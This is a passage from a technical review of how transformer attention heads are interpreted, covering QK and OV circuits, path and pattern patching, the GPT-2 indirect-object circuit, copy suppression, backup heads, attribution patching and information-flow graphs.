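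The head's OV circuit copied content stored at the attended position in every example Luger and colleagues examined. Its QK circuit matched a key feature that marks some content as relevant with a query feature that signals the model is about to produce such content. But these features were entirely different in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. The key features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. The researchers guess that this is one general behaviour, though they could not describe it precisely enough to test it on every text.

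A third head, in an early layer, has three behaviours. Researchers first studied it because it helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the pieces of years, since the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs each form three clusters, one for each behaviour. Luger and colleagues found few examples that did not fit one of the three, so a description based on line breaks alone would have left out most of what this head does.

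The fourth head, which was the hardest to understand, attends between places, people and teams, but not in the obvious way. In a sentence that Luger and colleagues wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi", who never played for Real Madrid, and not to "Modrić", who did. They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

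The weights show how this happens. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query vector for each country and its key vector for each city, subtracting the average in each case. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, while the similarity with the keys of cities elsewhere averaged +0.01. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the QK circuit turns a positive relation into a negative one. The head therefore picks out the foreign city mainly by giving less attention to the country's own cities.

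The results were less tidy on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The largest QK term paired a query feature for Ivory Coast with a key feature for Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambia feature at "a", an example of K-composition. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08, while the median weight for 51 other African countries was 0.27.

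This replacement test is better evidence than the attribution alone, because it changes the text and measures the result. It supports the same rule as the city sentences, although here the country at the reading position is the one that does not belong. Luger and colleagues think the rule describes only part of what the head does, because many of the head's examples do not clearly fit it.

### What the attributions miss

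QK attribution explains scores, but a head's routing depends on how scores compare across positions. Suppose the four matching cities in one of the test sentences each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0. Among these five positions, the softmax gives the foreign city a weight of 0.65 and each of the others 0.09. Attributing the foreign city's score would yield terms that add up to zero, which wouldn't explain why its weight is high, since that is due to the other four scores being lower.

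Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They can compute the terms for every position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to identify the ones that decided the competition. For the same reason, simple priority rules are easy to miss. A head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another, by giving the first kind higher scores. Luger and colleagues point out that they would not have noticed such a rule, because they examined one pair of positions at a time.

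An attribution also covers only the text it was computed on. When the text contained a year, the attributions paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the three digits after it, as expected of a head that handles every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then ran the head on a fixed sentence with different years. It attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that had not shown up in the attention patterns or the attributions.

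In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) combined both circuits to look for general rules in GPT-2 small. They trained SAEs on the outputs of individual heads and described when each output feature turns on. The simplest rules specify an earlier token and a current one. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" might turn on a feature that promotes "English". About 100 rules of this kind describe most of the features well, though those in later layers are harder to describe.

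Softmax competition produces other rules. If "Montreal" also appears, the head may score it higher than the other city, which shifts attention away from that city, and the content copied from "Montreal" may lower the "English" feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the feature turns on only when the distracting token is absent. They found such rules for more than a quarter of first-layer features. They also found a few counting rules, where the result depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

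Finding an absence rule requires both the QK circuit, which shows that the distractor draws attention, and the OV circuit, which shows that it opposes the feature. The texts that most strongly activate the feature are little help, since the distractor is usually missing from them. To simplify their search, Friedman and colleagues assumed that the features that attract attention are also the ones whose content matters. They note that this assumption can fail. For example, a head might attend to the previous token because of its position but copy the information that the token is an adjective.

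### Other ways to divide a score

The expansion works for any way of writing the residual stream or the weights as a sum, and an SAE's dictionary may not divide them as the head does. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start from a property that the researcher chooses. For each query, they take one key that matches it in that property and one that does not, keeping everything else the same. They average $q k^\top$ separately over many matching pairs and many non-matching pairs, then subtract one average from the other. Queries and keys encode the property along the main directions of the resulting matrix.

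Lee and colleagues checked the method on small trained heads that had to match two known properties. When a head had enough dimensions for both, the method recovered the number of dimensions each one used. Swapping two positions' keys along the directions recovered for both properties moved all the attention from one position to the other. When the head had too few dimensions, it packed the properties together and the method no longer separated them correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, they used the method to attribute scores to properties such as an item's category. The method also measures how much of each score the chosen properties leave unexplained.

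In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, trained so that few are necessary on any one input. Each attention score is then a sum of contributions from pairs of a query piece and a key piece, and the rotary encoding makes each contribution depend on the distance between tokens. One pair, active on nearly every token, gave higher scores to recent positions in several heads of the same layer. Removing its query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens across those heads, while removing other query pieces made no clear difference.

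The same routing rule can therefore operate in several heads at once. Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that these heads read different parts of the residual stream, which would let the layer copy more information from the previous token than one head could. A researcher who analysed only one head would identify the routing correctly but miss most of the content.

Some heads' routing may not reduce to a short list of simple feature pairs. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to learn query and key features that interact only in one-to-one pairs, and reported preliminary results in *Progress on Attention*. With one-dimensional features, they could not reproduce the attention patterns accurately while keeping the number of active features small. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many other features they added. The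 researchers suspected that some routing needs features with several dimensions, though they could not rule out a problem with training.

### Tracing the signals that cause attention

Another approach takes its directions from the QK matrix itself. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with one input direction, one output direction and a size. For a head, this gives

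$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k \,(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

where $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ is the matching direction on the key side and $\sigma_k$ is the size of the part. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, computed these terms for GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The sum has at most 64 terms for each head, apart from a small adjustment for biases. They set aside as noise the largest group of terms whose total was zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three.

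Each remaining term involves one direction at each position, so Franco and Crovella could measure how much every earlier head had written along that direction. They could then trace a head's attention back to its sources in a single run of the model, without patching. A later version, called attention-causal communication (ACC), identified contributions whose removal would stop the head from attending. It still used the scores before the softmax.

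Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, brought in the softmax with an improved version, ACC++. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions between which it attends.
2. Write the residual stream at each position as the sum of what the embedding and all earlier heads and MLP blocks added.
3. Split each of these outputs along the head's singular directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
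4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then remove them one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

ACC++ reports the signals removed in the last step as causes. It ranks them with integrated gradients, the averaging technique that Hao and colleagues applied to attention weights. Both the ranking and the removal use the weight after the softmax, so a signal counts only if it raises the chosen position relative to its competitors. Removing a signal on the key side also changes the competing keys. The method then repeats the steps for the heads that wrote the signals, which builds a graph for a single text.

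The graphs are much smaller than those from ACC. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from texts that activate it strongly. They counted a signal as interpretable if a model acting as judge accepted the description significantly more often for such texts than for random ones. On the IOI task, the results were:

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ | Interpretable signals, ACC++ |
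|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

A smaller, more readable graph is an improvement only if it leaves out nothing that matters. The signals are chosen so that removing them stops the head from attending, which directly tests routing. The labels are weaker evidence because a description only has to beat chance to pass. In the largest of the three models, more than two-thirds of the signals failed this test.

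ACC++ shows that the same head can attend to the right name for different reasons. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes the same signal at "to". One of the name mover heads attends from "to" to "Kelly" because these signals match. When the answer comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", that signal would pick out the wrong name. The same name mover head then relies on more general signals about repeated and parallel structure. The head copies a name in both cases, but different signals cause it to attend to that name.

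Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in the multilingual model mGPT. The model used many of the same heads for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but partly different signals. More closely related languages had more similar graphs, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

ACC++ does not trace why an MLP block wrote a signal, and its results depend on the threshold. It also follows only the signals that enter queries and keys, so it would not trace V-composition, in which an earlier head supplies the information that a later head copies. Its graphs show how a head came to attend to "Kelly", but not how the name's representation at that position was built.

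### Which half is harder to read

Researchers disagree about which circuit is more opaque. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) considers the QK circuit already legible, because attention patterns can be plotted and read, but considers the OV circuit opaque. A conventional 125-million-parameter model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Projecting its MLP outputs onto the vocabulary produced recognisable groups of superlatives and negative words. Projecting its attention heads' outputs produced incoherent lists, in which "worst" ranked below 44,000th.

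Oskin's remedy is to pass each entry of a head's value vector through a sigmoid function, which keeps it between 0 and 1. One can then read the entry as the degree to which some property holds at that token. Oskin trained five designs of this kind with extra pressure to make the entries selective, and 44 to 62% of the entries became clear detectors. The models performed about as well as a conventional one, but Oskin trained each design only once and at one size.

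In the HeadVis cases, by contrast, the QK circuit is harder to explain. The OV circuits of the rhyme head and the answer-selection head simply copy, but it is difficult to work out what their QK circuits match. An informal study calculated connections between features in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B from the weights alone, and it also found OV connections generally easier to interpret than QK ones. However, some of the OV connections made no sense, and the study ignored rotary encodings and relied on feature labels that were often poor. Jermyn and colleagues describe understanding why models attend where they do as the "core remaining problem".

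Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by reading a circuit. An attention pattern is the result of the QK circuit, so plotting it shows where a head attends but not why. The map for the Zambia passage shows a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" but does not show the Zambian feature that helped produce that weight. To interpret the OV circuit, Oskin looked for meaning in vocabulary lists and single entries of the value vector, while the other researchers used learned features, which make copying easy to recognise.

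The evidence that OV circuits are easy to interpret also comes largely from heads that copy. Bushnaq and colleagues found heads that attend to earlier punctuation and could identify the query and key pieces responsible. But to explain why the model carries that information forward, they would have needed to know how later layers use it. For heads that do not copy, it is still unclear whether the QK or OV circuit is harder to explain.

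## Changing queries, keys and values one at a time

To find out whether a model's answer depends on a head's routing or its content, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. Replacing the head's whole output with its output from another run cannot separate them, because the output combines the two.

Suppose a head reads from two positions with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. For simplicity, let each position's content be a single number, its effect on the logit of some word. This number is +1 at position 1 and −1 at position 2, so the head's output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The table shows what happens in three other texts when an experimenter inserts either the original output or only the original attention pattern.

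| Change from the original text | Weights | Contents | Output | With original output | With original pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights swapped | 0.1, 0.9 | +1, −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Contents swapped | 0.9, 0.1 | −1, +1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Both swapped | 0.1, 0.9 | −1, +1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Patching the whole output restores 0.8 whether the weights or the contents changed, so it doesn't show which one did. Pattern patching restores 0.8 only if the weights alone changed. When both are swapped, the head's output is the same as for the original text. Patching the output then has no effect, and the experimenter might conclude that the head treats the two texts alike. Pattern patching moves the output to −0.8, which shows that both the weights and the contents changed.

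### The interaction between routing and content

Let $A_j$ and $v_j = W_{OV}\, x_j$ be the weight and content of position $j$ in the original run, and let $\Delta A_j$ and $\Delta v_j$ be their changes in the other run. The change in the head's output is

$$\Delta h = \sum_j (A_j + \Delta A_j)(v_j + \Delta v_j) - \sum_j A_j v_j$$

Multiplying out gives three terms:

$$\Delta h = \sum_j \Delta A_j\, v_j \; + \; \sum_j A_j\, \Delta v_j \; + \; \sum_j \Delta A_j\, \Delta v_j$$

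The three terms are the effect of the new weights on the old contents, the effect of the new contents under the old weights, and an interaction that arises only when both change. When both are swapped, they equal −1.6, −1.6 and 3.2, which sum to zero.

The interaction term exists because the effect of attending to a position depends on what that position holds. When position 2 holds −1, moving weight from position 1 to position 2 lowers the output by 1.6. After the contents are swapped, position 2 holds +1 and the same move raises the output by 1.6, a difference of 3.2 between the two effects.

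So there may be no single answer to how much of a change came from routing. Patching the patterns gives −1.6 with the old contents in place and +1.6 with the new contents. Averaging the two gives zero for routing, and the same is true for content, so the averages hide both changes again. It is safer to report all three terms, or the results of patching in both directions.

The interaction is zero if only the weights or only the contents change. It is also zero if every position's content changes by the same vector, because the changes in the weights sum to zero.

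A careful choice of texts can remove it too. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda compares "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version in which "Mary" gives the bag. The texts are identical up to the second clause, and in a left-to-right model later words cannot affect earlier positions, so the keys and values at the first two names are the same in both runs. If what a head at the last word writes from those names differs between the runs, the difference must come from its routing.

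A change in routing can itself come from the query, the key or both. Since a score is the product of a query and a key, its change has three terms of the same form:

$$\Delta (q^\top k) = \Delta q^\top k + q^\top \Delta k + \Delta q^\top \Delta k$$

The softmax then turns the new scores into weights, so these terms do not simply add up to a change in attention.

### Path patching

Pattern patching can show that a head's routing matters, but not which earlier heads determined it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to answer that question for GPT-2 small. The experimenter picks a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the residual stream after the last layer. The method has five steps:

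1. Run the model on the original text and on a second text, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original text again, giving the sender its output from the second text and holding all other heads at their saved outputs from the original text. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. During this run, record the value that the receiver would take.
4. Run the original text once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.
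5. Compare the model's output with its normal output, and average the difference over many pairs of texts.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any influence that passes through them, but the measured effect still includes influence that passes through MLPs. Patching into a query or key tests for effects on routing, and patching into a value tests for effects on content. Researchers have since used path patching to study lying and pattern patching to study persuasion.

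### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of cases. They paired each text with a second one that had the same sentence structure but three unrelated names.

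They started with the final residual stream as the receiver. Only a few late heads had a large effect, and the three that helped most were the name movers. The more these heads attended to a name, the more strongly they wrote it, with a correlation above 0.81.

To find which heads influence the name movers, Wang and colleagues next patched paths into the name movers' queries. They left out the values because the copy scores had already explained the content, and the keys because they reasoned that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. Path patching identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads therefore help the model answer correctly by changing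 the name movers' routing.

The S-inhibition heads attend from the last word to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Their output contains a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which indicates where that name first appeared. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered texts. Swapping the order of the first two names, for example, inverts the position signal but keeps the token signal. The resulting logit differences were:

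| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these six numbers with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for unrelated names. Position thus matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals inverted, the model predicts "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it normally predicts "Mary" over "John".

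The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so another head must supply its position. Path patching into their values pointed to heads that act at the second "John". Altering the position signal in those heads' outputs caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the names but not their positions caused less than 8%. The main chain is:

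| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Output enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Word after first "John" | First "John" | Keys of induction heads |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Word after first "John" | Values of S-inhibition heads |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Values of S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Last word | Second "John" | Queries of name movers |
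| Name movers | Last word | "Mary" | Logits |

The S-inhibition heads move information about the position of the first "John" to the last word. This information is the content those heads carry, but it then sets the routing of the name movers by changing which words they attend to.

The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. They found gaps of up to 3.09, so the circuit leaves out parts that the model can use.

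Their account also predicts that if the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. The model originally gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 0.7% of texts. This share rose to 23% when "Mary had a good day" was added between the clauses, but was 0.4% when "John" was mentioned a third time instead.

Other models can solve the task differently. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task with six names. One model solved it perfectly with two heads in a single layer, so neither head could set the other's queries. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names and the other wrote roughly the difference between them, so the wrong name mostly cancelled out.

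### How much each input explains

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from a single sender to any set of paths. The researcher lists the paths that should matter, feeds the original text through them and an unrelated text through all the others, and measures how much the loss changes for each token. A score of 100% means the loss does not change, and 0% means the result is as bad as feeding the unrelated text through every path that involves the heads under study.

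Researchers tested the standard account of induction heads on a two-layer model without MLPs. In that account, the query and value come directly from the embedding of the token at their own position, and the key comes from a previous-token head. A refined version also allowed every first-layer head to pass on information about the relevant token, which is the preceding token for the key and the token at the same position for the query and value.

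| Input of the induction heads | Standard account | Refined account |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The standard account explains the content better than the routing. The refinement helped much less with the keys than with the queries and values, which suggests that the keys also contain information about tokens further back. Testing the heads' output as a whole would have given a single score, which wouldn't show where the explanation falls short.

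### Similar attention, opposite content

Patching two other late heads raised GPT-2 small's logit difference, so they normally reduce the model's preference for the correct answer. These heads, called negative name movers, lower the logits of the names they attend to. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), on ordinary web text.

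They found that head 10.7 mainly suppresses copying. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

McDougall and colleagues tested the two circuits separately. For the OV circuit, they calculated how the logits would change if the head attended fully to a single token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the highest-scoring key belonged to the same token. The match was much weaker when they built the query from the token's embedding instead, so the head does more than attend to earlier copies of the current word.

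They then removed everything from the head that this account does not cover. Keeping only the part of each position's content that lowers that position's own token preserved 81.1% of the head's effect on the predictions. Keeping only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly preserved 95.2%, so the account describes the content less completely than it describes which tokens contribute. Doing both preserved 76.9%. The separate losses of 18.9 and 4.8 points add up to 23.7, close to the joint loss of 23.1, so the two simplifications hardly interact.

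In the indirect-object task, name movers and negative name movers can have similar attention maps for different reasons. The S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". The negative name movers attend to whichever name the earlier layers are promoting, so the name movers' output causes them to attend to "Mary".

This kind of suppression can develop later in training than copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the same task through the training of Pythia models and found an early period in which the models favour the repeated name. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name in only 31.7% of texts.

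Dahiya and Blondin first identified heads whose outputs made the error worse, then tested what these heads copy by changing only their values. At the first mention of the repeated name, they replaced the heads' values with those from a text that had the other name there, leaving the queries and keys at that position unchanged. In all four models they tested, the heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name, and the correct name's lead over its closest rival increased by 0.21 to 0.97 logits. The heads therefore copy the name they read, which replacing their whole output could not have shown.

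In the 160M model, the head that suppresses the repeated name by the end of training put less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention at the model's low point, and it barely lowered the name's logit. Both the attention and the suppression grew as the model recovered. In terms of the three-term identity, new content has little effect while the weight on it is close to zero, and more weight helps only if the content lowers the name's logit. In three models, transplanting the corresponding head's final parameters into an early version produced 35 to 68% of the improvement that the model had made by the end of training.

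### Backup heads

Removing a head can change where later heads attend, which makes the removed head look less important than it is. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, and they named eight of these backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, while the others varied more in their behavior, with some attending equally to both names, for example.

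McDougall and colleagues traced the compensation to attention. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are promoting it, so they attend to it and copy it more once the name movers are removed. Negative heads then attend to "Mary" less and lower its logit less, because there is no strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress. The OV circuits stay the same in both cases. The negative heads account for 39% of the compensation. It is less clear what the backup heads respond to, because removing the direction that directly raises the logit of "Mary" from their queries had little effect on most of them.

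Path patching from a head directly to the final residual stream avoids this problem because it holds all the other heads fixed. It measures what the head contributes in a normal run, whereas a removal experiment measures how well the model performs without that head.

Nanda points out that the direction of patching also matters when components are redundant. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Copying either head's activation from a successful run into a failing run restores the answer, but copying either head's activation from a failing run into a successful run doesn't change the answer. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

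The cause of this redundancy is uncertain. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so would favor networks with backup parts. But Nanda reports anecdotal evidence of less, but still some, redundancy in models trained without dropout.

### Replacing patching with gradients

Each activation patch needs its own run of the model. For a text of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward run:

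$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})^\top \, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is an activation and $M$ is the measure of the output. The formula assumes that $M$ changes linearly as $a$ moves from its old value to its new one. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the formula agreed well with real patching for heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP.

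*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) showed that estimates for queries and keys fail when the softmax is saturated, with nearly all the weight already on one position. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and position 1's score is higher by 6, giving it a weight of 0.9975. The slope of that weight with respect to the score is only 0.0025. If a new key lowers position 1's score by 12, its weight falls to 0.0025, a drop of 0.995. The straight-line estimate of the drop is 12 × 0.0025, or about 0.03, so a key that completely redirects the head would seem to have almost no effect.

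Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. For a query at position $i$, the estimate becomes

$$\sum_j (A^{\text{new}}_{ij} - A^{\text{old}}_{ij}) \, \frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

This gradient includes the content at each position, so the estimate is the first term of the three-term identity (new weights with old contents) carried forward to the output. Correcting every query and key takes less computation than two forward runs. When Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching in Pythia-12B, this correction removed many of the cases where important queries and keys had ranked low.

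AtP\* also deals with cancellation. Suppose an activation raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by a quarter, the estimate is zero. AtP\* repeats the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the results, since an accidental cancellation is unlikely to occur in every repetition. Kramár and colleagues still use the estimates to choose candidates, which they then check with real patches.

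### Patching a single direction

A query, key or value can hold several signals, so some researchers replace only one direction of an activation. If $v$ is a direction of length one, and $a$ and $a'$ are the activations for two texts, the patched activation is

$$a + \left( v^\top a' - v^\top a \right) v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argued that such a patch can produce the expected effect even though the model does not normally use that direction. Its example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The first hidden value has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to it but is always zero.

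If we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch turns a difference in the disconnected first value into a change in the second, which is normally dormant. The third value, which normally carries the input, stays at 1, so the patch has not found where the network stores its input, even though it seems to have.

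Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's position signal. They used optimisation to find one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Both locations are between the S-inhibition heads and the main name movers. They patched in activations from a text with the first two names swapped. A 100% fall in the logit difference would mean that the two names' logits were equal on average.

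| What they replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

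Changing one direction in the MLP seems to have a large effect, although changing the whole activation has almost none. Most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that cannot reach the output is removed. The direction in the residual stream passes the same test. Another direction, calculated to shift the name movers' attention between the two names as much as possible, gave a fall of 111.5%, which ties the position signal directly to routing.

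Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Some of them had developed the optimisation method Makelov and colleagues used. They showed that the direction the toy network actually uses, the third hidden value, also fails the test. That direction is partly disconnected too, and when the disconnected part is removed, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also objected to the measure, because a 46.7% fall in the logit difference switched only 4.2% of answers. In their view, such a weak result means the search found no relevant structure in the MLP.

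Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden values can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. But they argued that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream. They also defended the measure by arguing that several components that each shift the logits by half could together change the answer.

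The two groups nonetheless agree on the main facts about this task. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and switched about 70% of answers by patching a direction in the residual stream, but 4% by patching one in the MLP. They added that many heads of layer 8 carry the position signal, since no single head's output was enough to switch any answers. The dispute matters for routing because a patched direction can redirect the name movers without being what normally directs them. Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole component, as in the table, helps to detect this.

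### Listing paths by query, key and value

Path patching requires a second text for every question, and not every text has a suitable counterpart. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, introduced UNPACK, which lists the paths behind a prediction from a single run, without patching or gradients. It starts from the logit of the predicted token and works backwards. At each head, it divides the credit among the positions the head read from, according to how much each position's weighted content contributed. It then splits each position's credit equally among the query, key and value, and traces each of these to the earlier components that produced it.

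Chen and colleagues checked whether the method recovers the connections Wang and colleagues had found. On each of 100 texts, they ranked the earlier heads, except those in the first layer, by their credit in a given branch.

| Connection | Branch | Median rank | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Key | 10 | 48% |
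| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% |

The contrast between the query and key branches supports Wang and colleagues' decision to set aside the name movers' keys, which they had based on argument rather than experiment. However, it is not a causal test, because UNPACK measures how much a component contributed in an unaltered run, and some components contribute heavily without mattering for the task. First-layer components, for example, received high credit whether or not a name was repeated, which Chen and colleagues could see only by comparing the results with texts in which no name repeats.

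The equal division into three branches is also an assumption. UNPACK can rank the heads that feed a name mover's query, or those that feed its value, but it cannot show whether the query or the value mattered more to the answer.

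## Information-flow graphs that hold attention fixed

UNPACK is one of several methods that draw a whole prediction as a graph, with nodes for the model's internal vectors or features and edges for the contributions between them. Two earlier methods, information-flow routes and attribution graphs, also take each head's attention weights as given, but they do not trace the queries and keys that produced those weights. Their graphs show what moved from one position to another, but not why a head read from the first position.

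### Information-flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) builds a graph with one node for the residual stream at each position after every attention block and every MLP. The edges into a node are the vectors that add up to it. For a node at position $i$ after an attention block, these are the residual stream before the block and, for every head and every position $j$ it can attend to, the vector $A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$. After an MLP, they are the residual stream before the MLP and the MLP's output.

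If the vector at a node is $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, an edge's importance depends on how close its vector is to the sum:

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge has no importance if its vector is at least as far from $y$ as the zero vector is. The other edges share the importance in proportion to their proximity to $y$.

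The method then searches backwards from the prediction:

1. Start with the residual stream at the last position after the last layer.
2. Compute the importance of every edge into that node.
3. Keep the edges whose importance is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.03.
4. Repeat for the nodes at the other end of those edges until the search reaches the embeddings.

When several heads connect the same two positions in a layer, the method combines them into one edge and sums their importances. MLP edges generally score higher than edges from single heads because the method does not divide an MLP's output.

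The strength of an attention edge depends on the attention weight and on the size and direction of the content. In the earlier example with three positions, a head's contributions to a logit were 0.08, 0.32 and −0.11, which sum to 0.29. If these numbers were the only vectors entering a node, their edges would have importances of 0.23, 0.77 and 0. Position 2 has the strongest edge even though its attention weight is only 0.11, because its content is large. A weight of 0.79 on content of 0.41 would give the same edge. Position 3 has no edge in the graph because its contribution has the opposite sign to the total.

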